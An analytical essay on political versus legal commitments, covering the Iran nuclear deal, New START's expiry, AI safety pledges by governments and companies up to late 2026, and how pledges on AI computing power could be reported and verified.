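Iran, the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran promised that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. The other participants promised to lift sanctions. The text describes both sides' steps as "voluntary measures", much as the Helsinki Final Act described notice of military exercises.

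*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) says the text of the Iran deal followed the State Department's guidance for nonbinding agreements. In November 2015 the department confirmed in a letter to Republican congressman Mike Pompeo that the deal was only a "political commitment". The Obama administration had little choice of form. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible", and majorities in both houses voted against the deal but could not stop it. President Obama carried out the American side by waiving sanctions under powers Congress had already given him.

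His successor could therefore reverse it just as easily. On May 8, 2018, President Trump withdrew from the deal and ordered American sanctions restored, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. If the deal was only a political commitment, leaving it broke no law. But Trump had a weaker claim to have kept the American promise than Reagan did when he gave up the SALT II limits. Reagan had made his promise conditional on Soviet restraint and had accused Moscow of failing to show it. The commitments in the Iran deal were meant to last for fixed numbers of years, and Iran was complying when the United States left in the third year.

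Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice that July. It relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries, because the deal contained nothing the court could enforce. In July 2019, about a year after the American withdrawal, Iran exceeded the deal's caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It declared in January 2020 that it would observe no operational limits, and began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. The UN's nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has put Iran's stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

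Iran maintained that it was exercising a right under the deal. The text allowed a participant to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if it saw "significant non-performance" by another and could not resolve the matter through the deal's own procedure. The Vienna Document has no such clause, so Iran had a stronger case than the states that suspended their data exchanges with Russia. Iran's first steps, taken about sixty days apart and easily reversible, fit the clause well. Enrichment to 60 percent is harder to defend as a measured reply to lost trade, since Iran had no civilian need for such material and could not unlearn how to make it.

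### Binding sanctions for a nonbinding promise

Six days after the deal, the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The council only "called upon" states to support the deal, which is normally the language of encouragement. It used the language of binding decision for the sanctions, including a procedure for bringing them back, known as the snapback:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
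2. The council has thirty days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step and so restore the sanctions alone. Every UN member would then have a legal duty to enforce them, which made the penalty for breaking this political commitment much heavier than the usual loss of voluntary cooperation. The deal itself was still not legally binding, because attaching a legal consequence to a breach does not make the breach illegal.

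Governments blurred the distinction between legal and political commitments when it suited them. Iran accused the United States of violating Resolution 2231 by leaving the deal, but if the resolution had made the deal's promises legally binding, Iran's own enrichment violated it too. The United States had insisted that it was free to leave, yet in August 2020 Pompeo, by then secretary of state, tried to trigger the snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. Under most political commitments, only a participant may complain of a breach, and the United States was trying to keep that right after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the council's fifteen members objected, and the Biden administration later withdrew the claim.

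France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27. Russia calls this illegal. Iran also rejects it and says Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, ending all obligations under it, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026). Whether the resolution expired depends on whether the snapback was valid, because a valid snapback would have cancelled the expiry three weeks earlier.

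Iran and Russia argue that the Europeans failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and did not properly use the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans have the stronger case on the resolution's text, which requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance. The objection has more force on grounds of fairness, because the American departure began the sequence of events and Iran had no comparable procedure for imposing consequences for it.

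Several different promises are in dispute at once, and it is easy to misjudge a breach by assigning it to the wrong one:

| Conduct | Promise concerned | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| US restoration of its own sanctions, 2018 | The 2015 deal | Political commitment |
| Iranian enrichment above 3.67 percent, from 2019 | The 2015 deal | Political commitment |
| Iranian failures to account for nuclear material to inspectors | Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA | Legal obligation |
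| Another state's arms sales to Iran after September 27, 2025 | The restored UN sanctions | Legal obligation, if the snapback was valid |

*Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board voted on September 9, 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council over nuclear non-compliance. Eight days later, an American proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran received eleven votes in the council, but Russia and China vetoed it. The panel had never started work, because the council had not approved any of the secretary-general's proposed members.

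The designers of the snapback made sure that no veto could keep the sanctions from returning, but the committees and experts that make sanctions effective still need the council's continuing agreement. France is studying other ways to enforce the measures. Gulf News mentions a monitoring team run by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would presumably give it no more weight than they give the snapback.

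### New START's limits after February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia said it would keep to the central limits but stop exchanging data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures. Russia had chosen which parts of a treaty in force to obey, as states more often do with political commitments.

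New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one year after it expired if the United States did the same. On February 5, 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump rejected an extension on social media and called for negotiations on a "modernized" replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service. He did not say whether the United States would stay within the old limits in the meantime. Six days later Russian officials said that Russia would keep to them as long as the United States did.

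The two sides may also have had a private understanding. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. If it existed, it was even vaguer than Reagan's promise not to "undercut" SALT II, and it would have expired in early August. Neither government could easily accuse the other of breaking it without first disclosing its terms.

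By August the talks had not taken place. Washington had shown no interest in preserving the limits and wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On September 28 the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization said they regretted that nobody had put the Russian proposal into effect (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

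On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The part of their statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) sets no limits on weapons. Russia says it is still committed to some smaller measures with the United States, including notice of ballistic missile launches.

The closest precedent is the SALT I Interim Agreement, which also expired while both sides still had weapons at or near its limits. In 1977 each government announced that it would keep observing the agreement if the other did, but only Russia made such an announcement about New START in 2026. The United States could therefore exceed 1,550 warheads without breaking any public promise, and Russia would then be free to do the same. The only clear breach would be for Russia to exceed the limits first without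 withdrawing its promise.

Russian officials have complained about American preparations. In *Гатилов* (2026), Мамров quotes Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, as saying that Washington had confirmed its readiness to put more warheads on existing missiles and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. But Gatilov acknowledged that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads. By Gatilov's account, then, the United States was ready to exceed the limits but had not done so, and the condition of Russia's promise still held in July. New START counted each nuclear bomber as one delivery vehicle and one warhead, so converting bombers back would break a limit only if the United States had no room left, as when it converted its 131st B-52 in 1986.

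It will be harder to tell whether Russia and the United States are keeping New START's limits than it was under SALT II, which mostly counted launchers and bombers that satellites could see. New START counted the warheads on each missile, and satellites can't show whether a missile built for eight warheads carries eight or four. The treaty dealt with this through declarations and inspections, and both have ended. So has the treaty's consultative commission, where the two governments could have argued about compliance in private.

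American law does not prevent a matching promise. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that further arms reduction agreements should be treaties. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch may still pursue political commitments, which may not need a Senate vote. The administration has evidently preferred to avoid committing itself.

### Why governments choose informal agreements

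The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments choose informal agreements to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, reach agreement quickly and quietly, or keep the freedom to change or abandon what they agreed. The wish to avoid ratification explains why the Iran deal was informal. Putin's offer to keep New START's limits fits the last two reasons, since it could take effect at once and lapse after a year.

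In *International Soft Law* (2010), the law professors Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer gave a less obvious reason for states to choose nonbinding promises. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, but the victim does not gain what the violator loses, so the penalty leaves the two states worse off overall. If states expect some breaches whatever they sign, they may prefer a promise with a lighter penalty, even if it leads to a few more breaches. Guzman and Meyer also thought nonbinding rules made sense where everyone gains by acting alike, as with technical standards, or where states expect to want different rules later.

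Officials describe similar calculations. An Environmental Protection Agency official told Bradley and colleagues that her agency prefers nonbinding agreements because it might lose its funding and be unable to perform. A Justice Department official called them "trust-building exercises" with countries such as China and Russia. Other officials wanted a binding text when they were less sure of the partner. A former government lawyer said the United States preferred a binding text when it "wanted the country to pay attention to the agreement". When President George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding agreement on cutting nuclear weapons, Putin likewise insisted on a legally binding one to constrain the United States, and the result was the Moscow Treaty of 2002.

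Bradley and colleagues also suggest that the order of performance matters. If two states exchange information every month, either can stop when the other does, so a nonbinding pledge works well enough. A state that must perform first has more reason to want a binding promise. By that reasoning, a nonbinding pledge was a poor form for the Iran deal. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete before it received the main sanctions relief, which the United States could cancel by presidential decision. The snapback protected the other participants if Iran failed to perform, but Iran had no similar protection.

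### How many nonbinding agreements there are

Nobody in the US government kept a central list of these agreements, so Bradley and colleagues built two databases. One holds more than 800 joint statements that the White House and State Department issued after high-level meetings. The other holds more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements from thirty-four agencies. The researchers obtained many of these agreements through freedom of information requests and lawsuits.

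The number of formal nonbinding agreements in the database has risen over time, while the number of binding ones has fallen. Executive agreements, which bind the country without a two-thirds Senate vote, fell from an average of 257 a year under President Clinton to 148 under Obama. The rise in nonbinding agreements is probably real, because nearly all the officials interviewed described an increase, but its size is uncertain. Agencies have worse records of their older agreements, which exaggerates the growth. The Defense Department had identified about 6,000 documents and released only several hundred, so the database's total is far too low.

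Many of the texts look like treaties. The State Department advises negotiators to avoid the word "shall" in nonbinding documents, but it appears in 45 percent of the formal agreements and in 31 percent of those that expressly disclaim legal force. About 65 percent contain a clause on termination or withdrawal, 24 percent refer to settling disputes and 20 percent provide for inspections. This supports Raustiala's point that a pledge can be as demanding as a contract, though few of these agreements resemble arms control. The most common promises are to coordinate regulation and exchange information.

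The databases show that political commitments are an ordinary tool of American diplomacy, but they record only what governments promised, so they cannot show how often governments complied.

### Whether legal form changes behavior

A fair test would compare how often states keep similar promises in binding and nonbinding form. This is difficult because states choose the form partly by how likely they are to comply. Nonbinding pledges may look reliable because governments use them for things they would do anyway, or weak because governments use them for the hardest subjects, where no treaty could win approval.

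A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose there are 100 easy promises and 100 hard ones. States keep 95 percent of the easy ones in either form, but legal form raises compliance with the hard ones from 60 to 70 percent. Suppose also that states put 80 promises of one kind and 20 of the other into pledges, and the rest into treaties:

| | Pledges kept | Treaties kept |
|---|---|---|
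| Easy promises | 95% | 95% |
| Hard promises | 60% | 70% |
| All promises, if pledges are mostly easy | 88% | 75% |
| All promises, if pledges are mostly hard | 67% | 90% |

Legal form has the same modest benefit throughout, but someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that pledges work better in the first case and that treaties work better by 23 percentage points in the second.

The problem has affected research on real treaties. In 2005 Jana von Stein reexamined evidence that states which made a binding commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments complied with that rule more than other states did. After correcting for the unobserved conditions that led states to make the commitment, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain them. Her finding concerns one economic rule and may not apply to weapons, but it is a good reason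 to distrust simple compliance rates.

Survey experiments avoid the problem by assigning the form of the promise at random. They measure public opinion, which matters if leaders fear punishment at home for breaking their word. In an experiment on attitudes toward torture, the degree of legal obligation made little difference. The precision of the rule and whether a third party helped enforce it mattered more. In another experiment, news that their leader had broken a trade agreement clearly affected only people who had no existing view on free trade. Those who had one reacted weakly. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021) argues that even nonbinding norms can shift public opinion and lead voters to expect their leaders to follow them.

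There is little direct evidence about arms control. These experiments concern torture and trade, and they measure survey responses rather than government behavior. If the torture result applied to arms control, breaking a precise pledge with outside inspectors would meet more domestic opposition than breaking a vague treaty. The Stockholm Document's precision and inspections would then have made it better designed than the unpublished understanding on New START, regardless of legal status.

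Another way to test whether legal form affects compliance is to compare behavior under the same limits before and after their legal status changed. SALT II's limits lost their interim legal protection in 1981, and New START's lost their legal force in February 2026, though the numbers stayed the same. But the Soviet Union encrypted its missile tests both before and after 1981, so the SALT II case shows no clear effect. When New START's limits lost legal force, inspections had already ended and the United States had not promised to keep observing the limits, so a later build-up would have several possible causes.

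Trump announced in May 2018 that he was withdrawing the United States from the Iran deal, which was a political pledge, and the last of the American sanctions returned in November. In February 2019 he gave notice that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, and it left in August. Each exit took about six months. The treaty required that wait and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the withdrawal, and the United States cited a Russian missile that it had been calling a violation for years. The United States could leave the Iran deal without showing that Iran had broken any of its limits.

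## 2023 to 2026: AI pledges and the record of keeping them

No government has yet promised another that it will limit, count or disclose the computing power it uses for AI. Since 2023 governments have mainly promised one another to talk about AI and share information. Companies have made more specific promises to governments, such as to test their models and hire auditors. Only a promise between states is a political commitment like the Helsinki Final Act. When a company breaks its word, a government has other ways to respond, such as passing a law, withholding contracts or, if the company misled customers or investors, taking it to court.

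### Promises between states

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 came out of a British summit on the most capable AI models. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, resolved to identify the risks of such models together and develop policies in response. The only date in the declaration is 2024, the year in which the signatories looked forward to meeting again. They met in Seoul that May. The pledge is hard to break because almost any policy on AI risk is consistent with it.

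The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it undertake to apply measures such as legal reviews and senior-level oversight to their military AI, and each state judges its own conduct. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The United States and China have reached two bilateral understandings. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance.

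The second understanding dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The text does not mention computing power. Each government published its own version, as Washington and Moscow had done with their SALT I statements in 1977. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which hardly differ except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement.

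Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but this was not yet a commitment. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so a limit on computing power was evidently not close.

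Outsiders could check whether the two governments hold their talks and open their channel, but they would find it much harder to show that one government had wrongly kept quiet about an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the threshold for an alert was still unclear, and that the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. Those statements also contain nothing like the Final Act's list of what a notice must include, which had shown what was missing from the Zapad-81 notice.

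On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It is still only a proposal, so no state can breach it yet. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

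### Promises by companies to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included having their models tested for dangerous capabilities, publishing reports on new models, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a model. The text did not appoint anyone to check compliance. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the change of president in 2025 did not end them.

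Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set its own thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

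Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. (The White House now lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, as the signatory.) Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, and that the accord originally contained no penalties or timeline.

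Under its terms, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
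4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is similar to how Ford described the Final Act, but Ford was speaking of promises by his own government. The accord's four layers are duties for the companies, although The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that Trump emphasized he had signed it "as president".

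The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

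The promises are not equally firm. Everyone will be able to see that a company with no auditor on January 1 has missed its deadline, but a company whose board committee has not met by January 31 can say it only promised to try, as with the optional measures in the Final Act. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Mascellino says they report to the company's own board and mentions no promise to publish their findings.

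The government has assigned officials to follow the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. Another official, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so the officials can ask questions and apply pressure but cannot penalize a company for breaking it.

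| Pledge | Who promised | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Nobody |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by 2024 | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies in the end | February 2025, for frameworks | Nobody; companies report publicly |
| US-China understanding, 2026 | Two states | November 2026, for the next talks | Each other |
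| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Auditors, boards, a government working group |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Britain's 2027 G20 presidency | "Independent checks", not yet defined |

None of these pledges limits computing power or includes a compute declaration. The closest the United States came was a legal requirement in Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed companies to report large computing clusters, with their location and capacity, and to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some companies also refer to computing power in their own policies. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised new safety tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold.

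### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

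The researchers could see only what the companies had published, so their results do not show that the companies kept about half of their promises. A company can guard its model weights well without describing how, and it had promised to invest in security but had not clearly promised to report on that investment publicly. A zero therefore means that outsiders have no evidence the company kept its word, and does not show that the company broke it. The researchers recognize this problem and recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

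A second difficulty is that a low score may partly reflect the limited scope of the promises. In the July 2023 text, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company that never built one had fewer commitments to keep.

The scores are more reliable for promises to publish something, such as the reports on new models, because failing to publish the document breaks the promise.

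### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main Seoul promise was to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so anyone can check which companies kept it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among those that had not. The Seoul text let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it did not excuse them from publishing a framework.

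The count gives every published framework the same credit. In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released only a draft, which applied to unspecified future systems, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed the deadline. The revised version appeared in August. xAI had clearly breached a small commitment, and it suffered little beyond bad publicity.

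*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. The companies had not promised to meet these criteria, so a low score is not in itself a breach. However, the frameworks generally failed to specify the capabilities at which a company would pause development, which makes it hard to tell when the Seoul promise not to develop a model applies.

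The most prominent accusation of breach concerned Google, which released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published a report on its safety testing only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The parliamentarians had a fair complaint about the spirit of the pledge, since a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. But the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised public transparency and set no deadline for it, so Google's delay is hard to call a breach.

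### Revising a pledge and breaking it

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

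Critics saw this as abandoning the promise that mattered most. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organized in November 2026 calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February decision. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026). The critics' best argument is that when Anthropic made its promise in 2023, competition was already the main reason to doubt that any company would pause, and a promise to pause is worth little if the company withdraws it once pausing would put it at a disadvantage.

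That is a serious criticism of the decision to drop the promise, but it does not show that Anthropic breached it. The 2023 policy allowed amendments if the board approved them and the company published them before they took effect. Anthropic announced the new terms, much as Reagan announced his change of policy in May 1986 before he exceeded the SALT II limits. Anthropic would have broken its promise only if, while the old policy was in force, it had trained a model that the policy prohibited.

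In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of the letter of its policy in several cases, including a round of safety tests that it finished a few days late. It judged that the risk had been minimal. For companies as for states, whether an action breaks a promise does not depend on how serious it is. These lapses were breaches, although they were trivial compared with the change of 2026, which was not a breach.

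The Seoul commitments complicate Anthropic's position because the company could amend its own policy, but could not alone amend a text it had agreed with other companies and two governments. If it now trained a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds, and justified this by pointing to its competitors, it could comply with its own policy and still break its Seoul promise. It could avoid the breach by raising its thresholds, since each company sets its own. Raising a threshold just before a model crosses it would formally be a revision, but other signatories could reasonably treat it as evasion.

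A notice period would make such evasion harder. Anthropic's 2023 policy required only that the company publish a change before applying it, so a weaker rule could take effect almost immediately. A clause like SALT II's, which required six months' notice and a stated reason, would give governments and competitors time to respond before the company acted on its new terms.

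## Judging a breach of a political pledge on AI compute

The simplest promise two governments could make about AI computing power is to tell each other how much they have. This would resemble the Vienna Document's yearly exchange of military data, with AI chips and data centers in place of troops and tanks. The exchange would not limit either side's computing power, but a government could still break the promise by declaring too little or nothing at all. If a declared number looked suspicious, the other side would have to decide whether it was a breach or a counting error.

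### Why a first agreement may be political

A US president who wanted this promise in a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, while a political commitment needs no vote. Presidents now send few treaties to the Senate. Bradley and colleagues count about 23 a year under Bill Clinton, about five a year under Barack Obama, and three in Joe Biden's first two years. Agencies also need the State Department's approval before they negotiate a binding agreement but not a nonbinding one, so officials could finish a pledge while the other side was still interested.

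A pledge is also easier to revise than a treaty. A list of chips that covers everything important in 2026 may miss the best ones in 2028, and officials can replace a nonbinding annex without going back to a legislature. A pledge can also be kept secret, which matters because a full declaration would show a rival where a country's most valuable data centers are. In 2015 Obama and Xi, whose countries are the two likeliest participants in a compute pledge, reached a nonbinding agreement on cybersecurity. Each government announced it in its own words, and neither had published the underlying text by 2023.

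The main argument for a treaty is that other states would find it more credible than a political pledge. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues that her office prefers binding agreements for sharing information, because the form "provides greater emphasis on the commitment". That preference is relevant to compute declarations, which also share information. A Senate vote would also show other states that support for the promise extended beyond the current president. Treaties on AI are possible, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which needs five ratifications to enter into force.

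*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of a far more ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence. Legal form matters more for such a limit than for a declaration, because a state that stops training larger models may be unable to catch up if its rival cheats. If a rival fails to provide a declaration one year, the state can withhold its own the next.

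Governments could also combine binding and nonbinding commitments. The Defense Department sometimes signs a short binding agreement and leaves the details of each program to nonbinding annexes. A compute agreement like this could legally require states to declare their chips and answer questions, while leaving the list of chips to a nonbinding annex that officials update.

### The duty to tell Congress

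An American pledge would be harder to keep secret today than in 2015. Under the Case Act amendments, which took effect in September 2023, the Secretary of State must send Congress the texts of certain nonbinding agreements every month, and must publish most of them within 120 days after they become operative. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) sets out a two-part test for which ones qualify:

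- The United States made the agreement with a foreign government, an international organization or another foreign entity.
- Either the agreement "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or a leader of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee has asked about it in writing.

The State Department's regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), cites the Helsinki Final Act as an example of a document with political but no legal force. It also lists signs of a significant impact, including a major new policy toward another country, effects on the rights or responsibilities of Americans, a need to change US law, and public interest. A pledge to exchange compute declarations with China would meet nearly all of these criteria, especially if Washington needed a new law to make companies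 supply the figures. The department has already reported a multilateral understanding on military AI and the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed on June 17, 2026.

The largest gap in the act is its exemption for instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The exemption holds even if a committee requests the instrument. Intelligence agencies would do much of the checking, so they might plausibly exchange the declarations too, and the administration could then leave the pledge out of its reports. The regulation also exempts most summaries of meetings between senior officials if they become public within 30 days. That would cover a summit statement announcing a pledge, but not necessarily a confidential annex defining its terms. Unwritten pledges are another gap, because the act requires officials to put binding oral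 agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no equally explicit rule for nonbinding ones.

The White House accord with American AI companies falls outside the act altogether, because it has no foreign participant.

The State Department often misses its deadlines for reporting international agreements to Congress and for publishing them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 311 agreements that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 88 were nonbinding, according to Hollis's *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026). GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that 90 of the 311 reached Congress late, including 25 percent of the nonbinding agreements and 30 percent of the binding ones. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time.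 The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, has sued over late and missing texts, and in August 2026 a federal court let most of the case proceed.

Reporting a pledge to Congress preserves the wording, which matters if somebody later alleges a breach, though it does not give Congress a vote on the pledge. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking an assurance, but the administration's fact sheet neither quoted the assurance nor dated it.

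### What states would declare, and how others could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of where chips are, six would track chip production, and five would require reports on how owners use their computing power. Most of these proposals are meant to support limits on AI development, but a registry could be set up first and on its own.

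If the declaring state cooperates, inspectors can visit its data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Inspections leave little error at the sites inspectors visit, but they reveal nothing about undeclared sites. A less intrusive method is to build chips that answer signals from servers around the world, so that the delay in each reply shows roughly where the chip is, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where the chips are, who uses them and for what, which governments could introduce in about a year.

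*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state has declared and showing that it has left nothing out. It describes six kinds of evidence. Security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters need more research before they can withstand determined cheating. Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work are closer to ready, but nobody can reliably estimate their margin of error, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

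A rival without access to a data center has to estimate how many chips it holds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does this from satellite images. Its analysts count the cooling units, work out how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the computers use. They then divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. For example, a site with 100 megawatts for computing would hold about 57,000 chips if each needed 1.74 kilowatts, or about 82,000 if they were an older model that needed 1.22 kilowatts.

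According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Errors at different sites can partly cancel out. If a country had 25 data centers of equal size, and each estimate had an independent error of this size, the 90 percent range for the national total would be only about 9 percent either way. If one mistaken assumption affected all 25 estimates, the errors would not cancel out, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. A government that reports a narrow range therefore needs to explain why its errors are independent.

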